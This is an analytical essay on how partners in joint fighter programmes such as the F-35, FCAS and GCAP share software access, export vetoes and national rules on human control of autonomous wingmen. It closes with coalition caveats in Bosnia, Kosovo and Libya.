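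AFP's *Bush, Blair resolve dispute over Joint Strike Fighter* (2006) reports that President George W. Bush and Prime Minister Tony Blair announced a settlement on 26 May. They agreed that Britain would be able to "operate, upgrade, employ and maintain" the aircraft and so keep "operational sovereignty" over it. According to FlightGlobal's *UK offered operational sovereignty over Lockheed*, Britain had particularly wanted to make urgent upgrades based on operating experience, and officials were still working out the details. Drayson signed the agreement on the programme's next phase on 12 December and said he had received "the necessary assurances" on access to technology, FlightGlobal reported.

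Britain had asked to read the code but settled for a promise about what it would be able to do. In November 2009, Jon Schreiber, who ran the programme's international affairs, told Reuters that the United States would not share the sensitive source code with any partner, including Britain. Defense Industry Daily's *F-35 JSF Program* presented the news as possible backtracking on the 2006 agreement. It may not have been, since the leaders' statement never mentioned handing over code, but the decision probably displeased the British minister who had threatened to cancel over the codes.

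The partners did obtain influence over mission data. At Eglin Air Force Base in Florida, one laboratory prepares the data for Australian and British F-35s and another for Norwegian and Italian ones. Their staff build the files the aircraft uses to match radar signals to enemy systems. Each country can so prioritise the threats that most concern it, but it must do the work in the United States and cannot change how the core software uses the files.

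Britain has gained less from the promise that it could "upgrade" the aircraft. It wants its F-35s to carry two European missiles, Meteor and Spear 3, but it needs Lockheed Martin, the manufacturer, to integrate them and doesn't expect to have them in service before the early 2030s. A British government that wanted a new limit on an autonomous function in such an aircraft would presumably also have to wait for the manufacturer to add it.

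### Israel's exception and the "kill switch"

Israel was not a full partner in developing the F-35, yet it has more freedom than Britain, the only top-tier partner. It may fit its own electronic-warfare equipment, communications software and weapons, and it does heavy maintenance at home. These arrangements allow it to add and load software, but they do not appear to include a right to read or rewrite the core American software.

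That freedom would only partly help a state apply its own rule on human control. A state with Israel's terms might add a check, such as a second confirmation from the pilot before the aircraft passes on an attack order, but it could not be sure that the core software never bypassed the check. Israel's example also suggests that political leverage matters more than formal rank in a programme, which is a reason for GCAP's equal partners to get their rights in writing.

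An old fear that the F-35 has a remote kill switch resurfaced in early 2025, during tension between Washington and its allies. Two allies had said publicly that they were reconsidering their future fighters, according to Breaking Defense (2025). On 18 March the Pentagon office that runs the F-35 programme stated, "There is no kill switch." Lockheed Martin's *There Is No Kill Switch Pentagon Denies F35 Rumours* also quotes the office's assurance that all operators have what they need to sustain and operate their aircraft.

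Customers had already said much the same. The Swiss defence department insisted that nobody could remotely control or block its F-35s, and that Switzerland needed no consent to use its weapons in its own defence. TWZ, which collected these replies in *You Don't Need A Kill Switch To Hobble Exported F-35s*, knew of no evidence for a kill switch.

The denials are probably true, but a customer can do little to check them. A kill switch would be hidden in the software, and looking for one requires access to the code. If the 2009 policy still holds, Switzerland lacks that access and was repeating what its supplier had told it.

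TWZ's headline raises the more important issue, the F-35's dependence on spare parts that circulate among the countries that fly it and on a steady supply of software and mission data. A fleet cut off from updates could still take off, but it would recognise fewer of the enemy's new radars each year. The realistic worry in 2025 was therefore the power to withhold updates, which an assurance about a kill switch does not address.

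The same dependence could weaken a national limit on autonomy even without a secret override. Suppose a supplier issues an update that fixes a serious security flaw but also removes the option to cancel standing orders when the link fails. A partner that cannot write or certify its own version must either accept the change or keep flying with the flaw.

### Airbus, Dassault and the price of know-how

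European partners have had similar quarrels with each other. In FCAS, the dispute over intellectual property centred on the difference between "background" knowledge, which a company brings to a project, and "foreground" knowledge, which the project produces. Partners usually expect to share the foreground. But an engineer who wants to modify a new fighter may also need to understand the older methods its designers relied on.

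Dassault did not want to hand over its know-how. Its chief executive, Éric Trappier, told French senators in March 2021 that if the programme collapsed, the company would have given that know-how to a competitor. The German side wanted enough rights to maintain and upgrade its own aircraft without depending on a French company. Both concerns were reasonable, and Trappier's has proved justified, because the joint fighter has since collapsed and German companies now plan one of their own.

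The companies also disagreed sharply over flight controls, the software that turns a pilot's commands into movements of the wings and tail. Dassault insisted on leading this work, and Airbus wanted a larger part in it. Authorities certify this software especially strictly because an error can crash the aircraft. The company that understands the software has strong influence over every later update.

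If the designers had kept flight and mission software separate, as BAE Systems reportedly intends for GCAP, Germany could have enforced a rule on human approval without access to Dassault's flight-control code. Rules for a lost link are harder to separate because mission software may order the aircraft to break off an attack and fly home, but the flight software has to carry out the order. A partner would therefore need at least a precise description of how the two interact.

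### Italy's complaint about Britain

In April 2025 the Italian defence minister, Guido Crosetto, told Amante and Balmer of Reuters that Britain was not fully sharing technology with Italy and Japan, its partners in GCAP. He urged London to bring down its "barriers of selfishness". He said Italy had removed its own barriers completely and Japan almost completely.

Crosetto did not say what Britain was holding back, as Forces News' *UK not sharing tech Tempest fighter jet project Italian defence minister claims* noted. The British defence ministry defended the state of the collaboration in reply, according to Aviacionline's *Tensions Emerge Within GCAP as Italy Criticizes UK Over Technology Sharing*.

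That reply did not satisfy Crosetto. *Italy's Crosetto slams British secrecy on GCAP fighter jet* (Kington, 2026) quotes him in January 2026 as saying that nothing had changed and that withholding technology from allies was "madness". He had ordered Leonardo to share its own technology first and would see whether the others followed. Britain would find it harder to give BAE Systems such an order, because the company is owned by private investors, while the Italian state is Leonardo's largest shareholder.

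Nobody outside the programme can tell which of the four powers was at stake without knowing which technology Crosetto meant. Italy may be unable to check the functions it is paying for if he meant mission software, but the quarrel has no bearing on human control if he meant the recipe for a stealth coating. He also had a domestic reason to press the point, because that same month the Italian government estimated its cost of designing and developing the aircraft at €18.6 billion, up from a 2021 forecast of €6 billion, and opposition parties objected. Crosetto's complaint is good evidence that an equal share in a company does not settle who sees what, but weaker evidence that Britain is hiding anything important.

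### American rules inside foreign aircraft

A partner can also lose one of the four powers to a state outside the programme. The American arms-export rules, ITAR, still apply to a controlled component once it is built into an aircraft. They set no minimum share, so a single part can be enough for them to apply. They also cover software, technical data and help from American engineers.

Suppose Japan buys an American target-recognition module and builds it into its own wingman. British engineers want to know how the module will respond to an order from a British fighter. Japan may be licensed to use the module and see some of the data, but it normally cannot share that data with the British without American permission. If Japan wanted the module to ignore a certain class of vehicle, it might have to ask the manufacturer, which might have to ask the US government.

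US export rules do not treat GCAP's partners equally. Since September 2024, under the AUKUS defence partnership, the United States has let approved organisations in Britain and Australia receive many controlled items without a licence. Italy and Japan have no such exemption. A British engineer might therefore be able to read a file about an American part that an Italian colleague could not open without a licence, even though their governments own equal shares of the design.

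Partners can avoid this by using no American parts, which takes time and money, or by using American parts only for jobs unrelated to choosing targets. The rules don't cover software that Europeans write for themselves without controlled American data or help, but difficulties arise when they connect it to an American machine.

### The European Union's condition

The European Union makes independence from outside control a condition of some defence loans. Under the Council of the European Union's *Council Regulation (EU) 2025/1106* (2025), its SAFE instrument lends member states up to €150 billion for defence purchases. For one group of products, which includes artificial intelligence and all but the smallest drones, the contractor must be able to decide on the "definition, adaptation and evolution" of the design without restrictions from countries or companies outside the Union. It must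 also have the legal authority to replace or remove any component subject to such a restriction. People in the industry call this the design-authority rule.

A separate rule limits components from outside the Union, the European Economic Area and Ukraine to 35 per cent of the estimated cost of all components. An American recognition module could be cheap enough to meet that limit easily but still break the rule about design if its licence barred the contractor from replacing or altering it. The design rule is therefore much more useful for control over autonomy.

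The rule has two large gaps. It gives the power to the contractor and does not require anyone to show the source code to the government buying the drone, so a company could comply fully while the air force had to take its word for how the approval check works. The rule also covers only restrictions from outside the Union, so it would not have helped Airbus against Dassault.

The regulation does not list crewed fighters among the products it covers, so it matters more for wingmen than for the GCAP aircraft. If Italy used a SAFE loan to buy a wingman with British or Japanese software, restrictions imposed by the British or Japanese government could make the purchase ineligible. The EU can relax this rule through agreements with countries that have a security partnership with it. Loan payments stop at the end of 2030, which will exclude many wingmen that air forces are still only considering.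 Germany did not apply for a loan, so the rule would affect a German purchase only if a borrowing state took part in it.

### European software in the Valkyrie

One wingman now on offer to Germany combines all these problems. Airbus has bought two Valkyries, uncrewed jets of about three tons, from the American company Kratos. It is fitting them with its own mission system, MARS, which contains an AI program called MindShare. In March, Airbus (2026) wrote that MindShare replaces the pilot and can coordinate a group of crewed and uncrewed aircraft. Airbus wants the Valkyrie ready for the German air force by 2029.

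In *Airbus and Kratos Fly Valkyrie Drone in Europe for the First Time*, D'Urso (2026) reports that the aircraft made its first European flight on 29 September 2026. It took off with a rocket, reached Mach 0.8 and accepted changes to its mission in the air. Flight tests with MARS are still to come. The next flight should take place in 2027, when Airbus also plans to team the drone with a Eurofighter. In *Germany Drops Boeing MQ-28 Ghost Bat Rapid Procurement Plan*, Newdick (2026) expects a broader competition to run into the next decade, so Germany may not buy the drone as soon as Airbus hopes.

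Airbus promises that MARS will ensure "full control" over software, mission applications, data and system hardware. Airbus wrote MARS, so it can read and change it, but it is unclear from the promise whether the German air force could do so without Airbus. The United States probably keeps some influence too, because engineers need data from Kratos to connect MARS to the airframe, and ITAR likely covers that data. Airbus calls the Valkyrie "sovereignly-controlled" but reserves "fully sovereign" for the Ravenstorm, its own drone, planned for 2032.

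Another foreign supplier, the Israeli company Rafael, is working with Airbus to add a data connection to a targeting pod that the Eurofighter will carry, so that the fighter's pilot can command the Valkyrie. If the pilot's approval travels through that pod, a German engineer checking the approval rule would also want to examine the pod's software.

Airbus has also described the human role in two ways. In its March announcement, it said that the Valkyrie could take on missions "fully autonomous or commanded by a Eurofighter". In July, Airbus (2026) wrote that an operator must give the final authorisation for all critical decisions. Both can be true if an aircraft flying by itself still needs a person to approve its use of weapons. But Airbus didn't specify in either statement whether approval is a fixed part of MARS or a setting that a customer can switch off. A buyer with the source code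 could check.

Concern about differing rules on human control of weapons is one reason European governments want their own software. *Flight of the Valkyrie* (Forrester, 2026) mentions differing approaches to guardrails, along with the fear of back doors and kill switches in foreign products. It also warns that separate national systems may not work together.

Germany can already read the source code of MissionOSBw, a mission operating system. Helsing, a German AI company, gave the code to the military procurement office in November 2026, according to hartpunkt's *Combat Fighter System of Systems Nucleus* (2026). The system is the core of a German combat-cloud project worth about €580 million, which Stan (2026), in *Helsing lands Germany's €580M combat-cloud contract*, describes as salvaged from the failed joint fighter. CPM Defence Network's *Softwarekern* (2026) welcomed the handover because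 it gave the state control of a central part of its digital sovereignty.

The handover may cover less of the kill chain than that suggests. Other companies may supply the applications that run on the operating system, so the program that identifies a launcher or proposes an attack could remain closed even if the operating system is open to inspection. To enforce its own limits, the procurement office would also need the right to change the code, compile it and load the result. It could demand all of this, at least for the part that authorises weapons, while several companies are still competing to supply its wingman.

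## Can one partner stop another from exporting the aircraft?

The GCAP treaty's preamble calls exports important to the programme's economic and political success, so the partners expect to sell the fighter to countries that had no part in designing it. Any partner may object to a particular customer.

A partner that makes parts for the aircraft can usually block an export by refusing to license them. If a German factory builds a section of the fuselage, for example, that section needs a German export licence before it can go into a fighter for a foreign air force, and a British assembly line can't finish the aircraft without it. Germany could refuse to license the German spare parts the customer will need for decades, too. Partners may also have agreed to give each other a say over exports. All four Eurofighter partners must agree to any export, according to Turkish Minute's *UK, Germany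 clear path for Turkey to acquire Eurofighter jets* (2025).

Export vetoes are the best-documented case of one partner's restrictions limiting the others, because governments gave their reasons in public and outsiders can count the aircraft involved. The Eurofighter sales are therefore a useful analogy for what might happen if one government wanted to withhold an autonomous function that the others were willing to sell.

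### Eurofighters for Saudi Arabia and Turkey

Saudi Arabia already had 72 Eurofighters and wanted 48 more. It signed a memorandum of intent with Britain in early 2018 for a sale that could be worth over £5 billion, according to Aviation Week's *UK Prime Minister Lobbying Germany Over Eurofighter Sale To Saudi Arabia*. That October, Germany halted arms exports to Saudi Arabia, citing the murder of the Saudi journalist Jamal Khashoggi in Istanbul and the war in Yemen, in which Saudi Arabia was fighting. Members of the German parliament later pointed out in a Bundestag paper that the halt did not cover the United Arab Emirates, Saudi Arabia's most active ally in that war.

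France, Britain and Spain did not join Germany's freeze on arms exports to Saudi Arabia, but it still affected them. Shephard's *Germany extends Saudi arms export freeze till end of March* (2019) reports that EU partners protested because the ban had hit joint projects, including the Eurofighter and the older Tornado. When Germany extended the ban to the end of September 2019, it also prolonged existing licences by nine months, provided that no weapon systems were delivered before the end of the year, according to The Defense Post's *Germany extends ban on arms exports to Saudi Arabia* (2019). This concession presumably let companies keep building.

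In July 2023 Chancellor Olaf Scholz said there would be no decision "any time soon" on the new order for 48 aircraft, as Shephard's *Germany to postpone decision on Eurofighter sale to Saudi Arabia* reports. The three parties in his coalition had agreed not to arm countries involved in the Yemen conflict. Britain lobbied Berlin and, according to newspaper reports that Aviation Week cites, considered using a legal clause to force Germany out of the programme temporarily and have other partners make the German parts. If that clause exists, partners may be able to get around a veto, but setting up new production lines would have taken time and might have done lasting damage to the partnership.

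Germany reversed its position in January 2024. On a visit to Jerusalem, Foreign Minister Annalena Baerbock said Germany could no longer justify blocking the sale, because Saudi Arabia had helped to stop missiles fired at Israel by the Houthis, a Yemeni armed group. Her Green party was divided, and one of its leaders objected at once, according to Bloomberg's *Germany Signals It May Lift Veto on Eurofighter Sale to Saudi*. Defense News' *German leaders abandon blockade of Eurofighter sale to Saudi Arabia* (2024) reports that Scholz backed Baerbock the next day. A government spokesman told DW that the Saudi air force had used Eurofighters to shoot down some of the missiles. An analyst quoted in Shephard's *Sky high diplomacy* believed British and Italian pressure had also contributed.

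Similarly, the German cabinet committee that decides on sensitive arms exports blocked the sale of 40 Eurofighters to Turkey because of the country's tensions with Greece, according to Bloomberg Government's *UK, Turkey Sign Eurofighter Deal After Germany Gives Nod* (2025). Germany approved the sale on 23 July 2025, under a new chancellor, and Britain signed a preliminary agreement with Turkey the same day.

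In both cases Germany objected to the customer, not to the aircraft's capabilities. It changed its mind because of events and politics that the other partners could not predict and could do little about. A refusal can also reduce sales after it ends. RAND's *Lessons for Industrial Resilience* (2024), written a few weeks after the Saudi reversal, noted reports that Saudi Arabia might split its order between Britain and France, and suggested that the Saudis might want to reduce the risk of future limits on spare parts. RAND advised Britain to settle export rules with its partners early in the next programme, while it could still influence the design and the division of work.

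### Limiting the veto by treaty

France and Germany had tried to prevent such disputes half a century earlier. According to B2's *Les accords Debré-Schmidt sur les exportations de matériels militaires produits en commun* (2019), their defence ministers, Michel Debré and Helmut Schmidt, agreed in two steps, on 7 December 1971 and 7 February 1972, that neither government would stop the other from exporting weapons they had developed or produced together. However, both countries still vetoed exports that contained the other's components, according to *UK's accession to the Agreement on Defence Export Controls*, an analysis by the law firm Hogan Lovells.

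Germany's halt on arms exports to Saudi Arabia made the problem urgent, because France kept selling to the Saudis and the two partners were about to develop a fighter and a tank together. Chancellor Angela Merkel and President Emmanuel Macron agreed on new, legally binding export rules in Toulouse in October 2019, according to Mediapart's *France and Germany agree new rules disputed arms exports*. The governments rewrote the text when Spain wanted to join, and all three countries signed the new version on 17 September 2021. It has been in force since June 2022, and Britain joined on 5 December 2025, according to the Dutch government's treaty database entry, *Agreement on Defence Export Controls*.

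The agreement's best-known provision, its 20 per cent threshold, would not apply to a fighter that governments develop together. Article 1 of the English text, the UK government's *Agreement on Defence Export Controls*, covers joint government programmes and sets no percentage. A partner may oppose another's export only in "exceptional situations" in which the sale compromises its own direct interests or national security. It must object within two months of hearing about the proposed sale, enter high-level talks and make every effort to propose alternatives.

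The threshold covers parts that a company in one member state supplies for another's weapon outside any joint programme. If those parts make up less than 20 per cent of the weapon's value, the supplier's government must license them without delay. The calculation leaves out maintenance, spare parts, training and repairs.

The UK government's *Guidance for Certificate of Integration* (2026) gives an example that could apply to a British wingman sold abroad for €10 million. A French company supplies parts worth €300,000, or 3 per cent of the price, directly to the British manufacturer. A German company supplies a package worth €3 million, or 30 per cent, but half of it comes from France. The French share is therefore 3 plus 15, or 18 per cent, and the German share is 15 per cent. Both are below the threshold, so neither government should hold up the sale. If 60 per cent of the German package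 came from France, the French share would rise to 21 per cent, and France could assess the sale under its ordinary rules.

A government may still refuse if the sale compromises its direct interests or national security, as it may with joint programmes. The threshold does not apply to listed sensitive goods, including guns, ammunition, bombs, missiles and their homing seekers, tank turrets, and the engines and complete airframes of crewed combat aircraft.

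That list includes neither targeting software nor the engine of an uncrewed aircraft. The threshold therefore has the same weakness as the 35 per cent limit in the EU's loan rules, because a program that costs little can determine what a wingman attacks. If a German company supplied such a program for a British wingman, Germany would normally have to grant an export licence and let Britain judge the customer.

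The 2019 Franco-German agreement makes objections to joint exports less likely but leaves national controls in place, the British government told parliament in the Ministry of Defence's *Government Response to Lords International Agreements Committee 13th Report*. French officials overstated its effect when they said it removed either country's power to halt a joint export, as reported in Shephard's *France, Germany break impasse on arms exports*. Nobody has defined "direct interests", a term used in the agreement's exception. Germany would have struggled to show that the murder of a Saudi journalist threatened its national security, but it could have argued that it had a direct interest in not arming one side in Yemen. Its worry about Turkey and Greece, two NATO allies, would have been easier to fit under the exception.

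Article 1 can apply to existing programmes as well as new ones, according to the UK government's *Guidance on Agreement on Defence Export Controls* (2026). It could therefore apply to the next Eurofighter dispute between Britain, Germany and Spain, although Italy, the fourth partner, has not joined the agreement.

### Articles 50 and 51 of the GCAP treaty

GCAP has its own rules, because Italy and Japan are outside the European agreement. Article 50 of the treaty text from the Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office requires each partner to support another's wish to export "to the maximum extent possible". The duty is subject to each partner's laws and to "due consideration of the direct interests of national security". If a partner has concerns about a customer, all three must begin high-level consultations "without undue delay" and look for a solution.

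Article 51 requires the partners to set up a common mechanism for exporting the aircraft, its subsystems and its technology. The GCAP Agency runs the mechanism, but only as far as each partner's national law permits. The details are left to a further arrangement.

These articles discourage a partner from refusing an export but do not rule it out. A partner does not break Article 50 by refusing a sale that its law forbids, because the duty to support exports is subject to national law. Unlike the European agreement, the treaty sets no deadline for objections and does not require the objecting partner to offer alternatives, though the further arrangement may add both requirements. If the talks fail, the treaty provides only for more consultation.

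If Germany joined GCAP, the partners would have different obligations to one another. The European agreement applies wherever two or more of its members take part in the same government programme, so Britain and Germany would be bound to each other by its stricter commitments, including the two-month limit. Italy and Japan would have to do only what the GCAP treaty requires, both for each other and for the other two partners.

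### Japan's conditions

Japan had the strictest export rules of the three partners when GCAP began. It allowed exports of finished equipment in only five categories (rescue, transport, warning, surveillance and minesweeping), which excluded fighters. On 26 March 2024 it amended its guidelines to allow exports of the GCAP fighter to countries outside the programme.

Japan attached three conditions, which a table in the Government of Japan's *Review of the Three Principles on Transfer of Defense Equipment and Technology* (2026) sets out. The buyer must have an agreement with Japan on transfers of defence equipment, which obliges the buyer to use the equipment in keeping with the UN Charter. Combat must not be taking place in the buyer's country as part of an armed conflict. Finally, the whole cabinet must approve the sale, in addition to the four ministers who decide on other arms exports.

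On 21 April 2026 Japan abolished the five categories and allowed exports of all kinds of finished weapons in principle, but it kept the conditions for GCAP. The fighter had been an exception to a ban, but Japan now controls it more tightly than its other weapons. Japan may export a destroyer to a country at war if Japan's own security requires it, but the National Security Council's *Implementation Guidelines for the Three Principles on Transfer of Defense Equipment* (2026) allow no such exception for GCAP aircraft.

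Saudi Arabia and Turkey, whose purchases Germany had delayed, were not among the 17 countries that had a transfer agreement with Japan in April 2026, according to the Japanese Cabinet Secretariat's *Revision of the Defense Equipment and Technology Transfer System* (2026). Under Japan's rules, neither could buy the new fighter until it signed one. Canada, GCAP's first observer, was not on the list either, but this would matter less if it joined as a partner instead of buying as a customer.

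The conditions seem to concern aircraft that Japan itself exports. If Britain or Italy assembled a fighter for a foreign customer, Japan would have to rely on its general rule that a country receiving Japanese equipment needs Japan's consent before passing it on. Japan treats parts more leniently than whole aircraft, and may supply them even to a country in combat. A customer that went to war after delivery could therefore keep receiving Japanese parts, unless Japan decided otherwise in that case.

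More changes may follow by the end of 2026. Xinhua's *Japanese gov't eyes removing reference to non-nuclear principles from arms export document* (2026), citing the Asahi Shimbun, reports that the Japanese government plans to add provisions on developing weapons with exports in mind. The main changes are to the preamble, and *「弱化」無核三原則？* (吳, 2026) summarises a Kyodo report suggesting that Japan will apply its export rules much as it does now.

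### What could an exported aircraft do by itself?

Suppose a Gulf state orders 40 of the new fighters when Britain allows standing orders to wingmen but Italy has disabled that function in its own fleet. Someone would have to decide which version the customer gets.

Past practice suggests that the partners would export the fuller version. A representative of the Eurofighter consortium told Janes that export customers receive the same high-end capabilities as the partners. If GCAP did the same, the standing orders and the radar would both go to a state that had taken no part in the partners' discussions and might have no published policy on autonomous weapons.

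The exporting government could license only a restricted version of the aircraft. Italy could use the Article 50 consultations to offer its support for a British sale if the export version lacked standing orders. Edgewing, as design authority, would then have to produce and maintain that version. The United States might also have a say if the aircraft contained American parts covered by US export controls.

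If the restriction is only a setting, a customer that is allowed to change the software can reverse it. Removing the code is safer, but Edgewing must then test and update another version. Removal also makes the aircraft less attractive, and a customer that dislikes the limits can look for another supplier, as Saudi Arabia reportedly did during the German veto.

The partners would keep some influence after delivery, because software is also an export. The UK government's *Open General Export Licence (Military Goods)* (2026), which covers the Eurofighter Typhoon, lists software and technology as controlled goods. A government could refuse to license an update that restored standing orders, provided it knew what the update contained. Refusal would not stop a customer that could write the function itself.

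The partners would find it harder to jointly control exports of wingmen. If Britain develops its own and uses no Italian or Japanese parts, it can sell them without asking either partner. Italy would then have influence only over the shared fighter, particularly over which orders the crew of an exported fighter can send to wingmen.

The GCAP treaty, the European agreement and Japan's guidelines do not mention autonomy, but a partner could still base an objection on their general wording. Japan's officials must consider the equipment's technical sensitivity and how the buyer will use it, and that review could cover an autonomous function. The UN Charter condition is less useful, because the Charter governs when a state may use force rather than how its aircraft choose targets. Germany's export policy rejects fully autonomous lethal weapons, and the draft text from the Geneva talks would limit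 transfers of unlawful ones, but a wingman that needs a pilot's standing order probably falls into neither group.

A partner that wants limits on exported aircraft will therefore have to negotiate them before the first delivery, most obviously through the mechanism under Article 51. Germany could lift its veto on exports to Saudi Arabia within two days, but a government has no comparable way to take back an autonomous function once it has let a customer receive it and the means to maintain it.

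## How have coalitions flown together under different national rules?

The partners will probably fight most of their future wars in coalitions, with each government's rules applying to its own aircraft. There is no public record of a coalition flying armed autonomous wingmen under different national rules. The closest analogy is crewed aircraft, which air forces have flown together under different national rules since the 1990s.

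### National caveats and red cards

A national caveat is a limit that a state places on what its forces may do in a coalition operation. *Conceptualizing caveats for political research* (2018) says researchers have no agreed definition beyond that, and suggests looking for two kinds. A direct caveat is a difference between a state's rules of engagement and the coalition's, such as a ban on firing at ground targets. An indirect caveat limits which tasks a contingent accepts or where it may go. A rule that a person must approve every attack by a wingman would be a direct caveat if the coalition's rules were looser.

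Some governments dislike the word "caveat". *NATO at War*, a 2009 paper on Afghanistan by Auerswald and Saideman, reports that German officers denied that Germany had any caveats but admitted that its troops faced several restrictions.

States normally declare their official caveats to the coalition, and NATO planners have collected them in spreadsheets since at least the Bosnian operations of the 1990s. Larkin and Bartels (2020), in *A Foreign Perspective on Legal Interoperability*, describe such a spreadsheet as a list of the formal legal or political limits that keep a commander from using national forces fully in line with the agreed plan. Auerswald and Saideman report that two senior NATO officers put the number of known restrictions in Afghanistan at between 50 and 80.

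Nobody knew how many caveats (national restrictions on the use of forces) countries had left undeclared. A commander usually discovers an undeclared caveat when a contingent refuses an order, which is too late to plan around it. *National restrictions in multinational military operations* (Mello, 2019) reports that in 2005 NATO's parliamentary assembly wanted fewer caveats overall but emphasised ending the undeclared ones.

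A caveat can also restrict what information a country shares. Germany's mandate for the NATO mission in Afghanistan excluded the separate American-led counter-terrorism operation there. Germany therefore did not share pictures taken by its reconnaissance aircraft if they might be used in that operation, even with allies who took part in both missions.

Suppose staff at the air operations centre, the headquarters that assigns aircraft in a campaign, find a mobile missile launcher on a coast road and want to destroy it that afternoon. A planner checks the matrix of national restrictions and sees that one ally flies only reconnaissance and another may not bomb near houses, so the planner offers the target to a third. That ally's "red card holder", an officer who can refuse on the nation's behalf, then receives the images and intelligence. According to Utrecht University's summary of research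 by Jacobsen and Saugmann, legal and intelligence experts help the officer decide whether the nation's forces are allowed to strike the target, want to, and have suitable weapons available. If the officer refuses, the planner can try another ally.

The decision can still change after take-off. Pilots usually hold the red card once they are in the air, because only they can see whether the situation on the ground has changed. British aircraft turned back from bombing missions over Libya in March 2011 because there were civilians in the area, according to *NATO at War* (2014). This is the opening chapter of a later book by Auerswald and Saideman and has the same title as their paper.

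A red card holder can overrule a much more senior officer. When the Canadian general Rick Hillier commanded NATO's forces in Afghanistan in 2004, he had to ask a Canadian colonel for permission to deploy Canadian troops, according to *The politics of multinational military operations* (Mello and Saideman, 2019).

### Why close allies reach different legal answers

Legal interoperability is the ability of allies to fight together while each protects its own legal position. Goddard (2017), a barrister in the Royal Navy, gives the fullest account of it in *Understanding the Challenge of Legal Interoperability in Coalition Operations*. He starts from the rule that a state is responsible for what its armed forces do. The rule has exceptions for forces placed under another state or an international organisation, but courts have interpreted these exceptions narrowly.

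The European Court of Human Rights attributed the conduct of Dutch soldiers in Iraq to the Netherlands even though they were serving under a British headquarters, partly because the Dutch government had kept its own rules on the use of force. The Dutch Supreme Court went further in a case about peacekeepers who had evicted people from their compound at Srebrenica in Bosnia. It held the state responsible partly because the government could have prevented the evictions if it had known in time. By that reasoning, a government that keeps a red card can hardly disclaim responsibility for what its forces do. Since it will have to answer for them anyway, it has good reason to keep the card.

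A state can fight beside an ally that follows looser rules because it is not generally responsible for what that ally's forces do. Helping the ally, for example by sharing intelligence, raises separate questions.

Goddard traces the differences between allies to four sources, the most obvious being that they have signed different treaties. In 2017, 21 of the United States' 27 NATO partners belonged to four treaties on the conduct of war, landmines and cluster munitions that the United States had not joined. But many of the rules in such treaties bind every state as customary law, so Goddard thinks that allies differ more in how they interpret shared rules than in which rules bind them. For example, the United States counts property that sustains an enemy's war effort as a military target, which can include some economic targets. Many of its allies regard the same property as civilian.

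Allies can also agree on a rule and apply it differently. Two officers given the same facts may disagree about whether the expected harm to civilians is excessive relative to the military advantage, because their training and experience differ. Finally, governments accept different amounts of legal risk. A European government may face a binding judgment from the European Court of Human Rights, while a state that has joined only the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights faces non-binding findings from the UN Human Rights Committee.

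All six partner states in FCAS and GCAP are parties to Additional Protocol I, so their disagreements over an autonomous attack would come mostly from how they interpret and apply it and how they judge risk. These differences are the hardest to enter in a matrix because a government may not know its own answer until a particular case comes up.

In theory, a coalition could handle such differences in two ways. It could adopt the strictest member's position on every point, which is simple but stops some states from doing things they consider lawful. Or it could ban only what every member bans and let each state add its own limits, but commanders would then have to remember who may do what. Real coalitions end up somewhere in between, and Goddard expects common rules to become more useful as forces become more integrated. Stephens (2006) writes in *Coalition Warfare* that much of a coalition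 lawyer's work is bringing national rules of engagement into line with those of the lead nation, usually the United States.

### Bosnia and Kosovo

From 1993 to 1995, NATO could bomb targets in Bosnia only if the United Nations also agreed, an arrangement known as the "dual key". The UN was more reluctant than NATO because Bosnian Serb forces could retaliate against its lightly armed peacekeepers. When those forces advanced on Srebrenica in July 1995, the Dutch peacekeepers there asked repeatedly for air support. The little support they received came late, and the town fell. The UN then transferred its authority to approve strikes from a civilian official to its military commander, and NATO began a sustained bombing campaign at the end of August.

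Two organisations held the keys in the dual-key arrangement, so it was not a national caveat, but it shows how the most cautious party can stop everyone. Planners could not offer the target to a more willing air force, because the UN's refusal applied to every air force. The arrangement explains only part of the delay at Srebrenica, as some UN commanders also doubted that bombing was wise.

In the Kosovo war of 1999, NATO bombed Serbia for 78 days. UN officials no longer had a veto over air strikes, but the allies had to agree among themselves. They argued over which targets to hit, when to pause the bombing and whether to prepare a ground invasion. France, for example, opposed attacks on bridges in Belgrade. An influential ally's objection could take a target off the list for everyone, so the strictest member's view on targets sometimes prevailed.

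Limits on a state's own aircraft were much less disruptive. Mello recounts that German Tornados carried missiles that home in on air-defence radars but did not bomb other targets, and that Norway ruled out ground attacks by its F-16s. Other air forces did the bombing, and the German Tornados helped by protecting those forces' aircraft.

The United States, the strongest ally, also restricted its own forces. It sent Apache attack helicopters to Albania, and NATO commanders thought them the best weapon against Serb ground forces. But President Bill Clinton's administration never let them fight because it feared being drawn into a ground war. The United States also scheduled its stealth bombers and cruise missiles in a separate tasking order that its allies did not see. This let it act without discussing every detail with them, but it also wanted to protect military secrets, so the separate order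 is only weak evidence that it was avoiding allied vetoes.

Norway's caveat left its air force looking irrelevant, according to Nisser (2026) in *Beyond the manual*, and over the next twelve years it prepared for offensive operations.

### Libya and Islamic State

Norway used the new capability over Libya in 2011. On 17 March, the UN Security Council authorised force to protect civilians, and French aircraft opened the campaign two days later (Anrig 2014, in *Allied Air Power over Libya*). The campaign lasted until 31 October, and the coalition suffered no casualties, according to RAND (2015).

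Slides from CIPS (2014), a research centre in Ottawa, sort the allies in the 2011 Libya campaign into those that bombed, those that patrolled the no-fly zone, those that enforced the arms embargo at sea, and those that did nothing. Ten nations, six of them European, flew bombing missions, according to the International Center for Transitional Justice. NATO alone had 28 members. The Netherlands sent fighters but would not let them attack ground targets.

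Germany, which had abstained in the Security Council vote on Libya, pulled its crews out of NATO's AWACS radar aircraft. This is the episode most like a joint aircraft programme, because NATO owns these aircraft in common and flies them with mixed crews. Other countries had to fill the German seats, whereas a refusal to send a German squadron would have left other squadrons unchanged. The flights continued, and Germany offset some of the burden by sending AWACS crews to Afghanistan, which freed allied crews for Libya.

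At the other extreme, some states set few limits. *Good News* (Jakobsen and Møller, 2012) reports that all parties in the Danish parliament backed the mission, as did 78 per cent of the public, the highest figure in any country that took part in the opening phase. Norway dropped nearly 600 bombs but played little part in choosing the targets, according to Science Norway's *Norwegian Air Force left decisions to others in Libya*. A Norwegian commission later examined how much control the country had exercised.

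A state with few caveats was still responsible for what its bombs hit. Years later, documents showed that Danish aircraft had taken part in strikes that killed 14 civilians, and Denmark's defence ministry said it would review them. None of the other nine bombing nations had yet acknowledged a possible link to civilian deaths.

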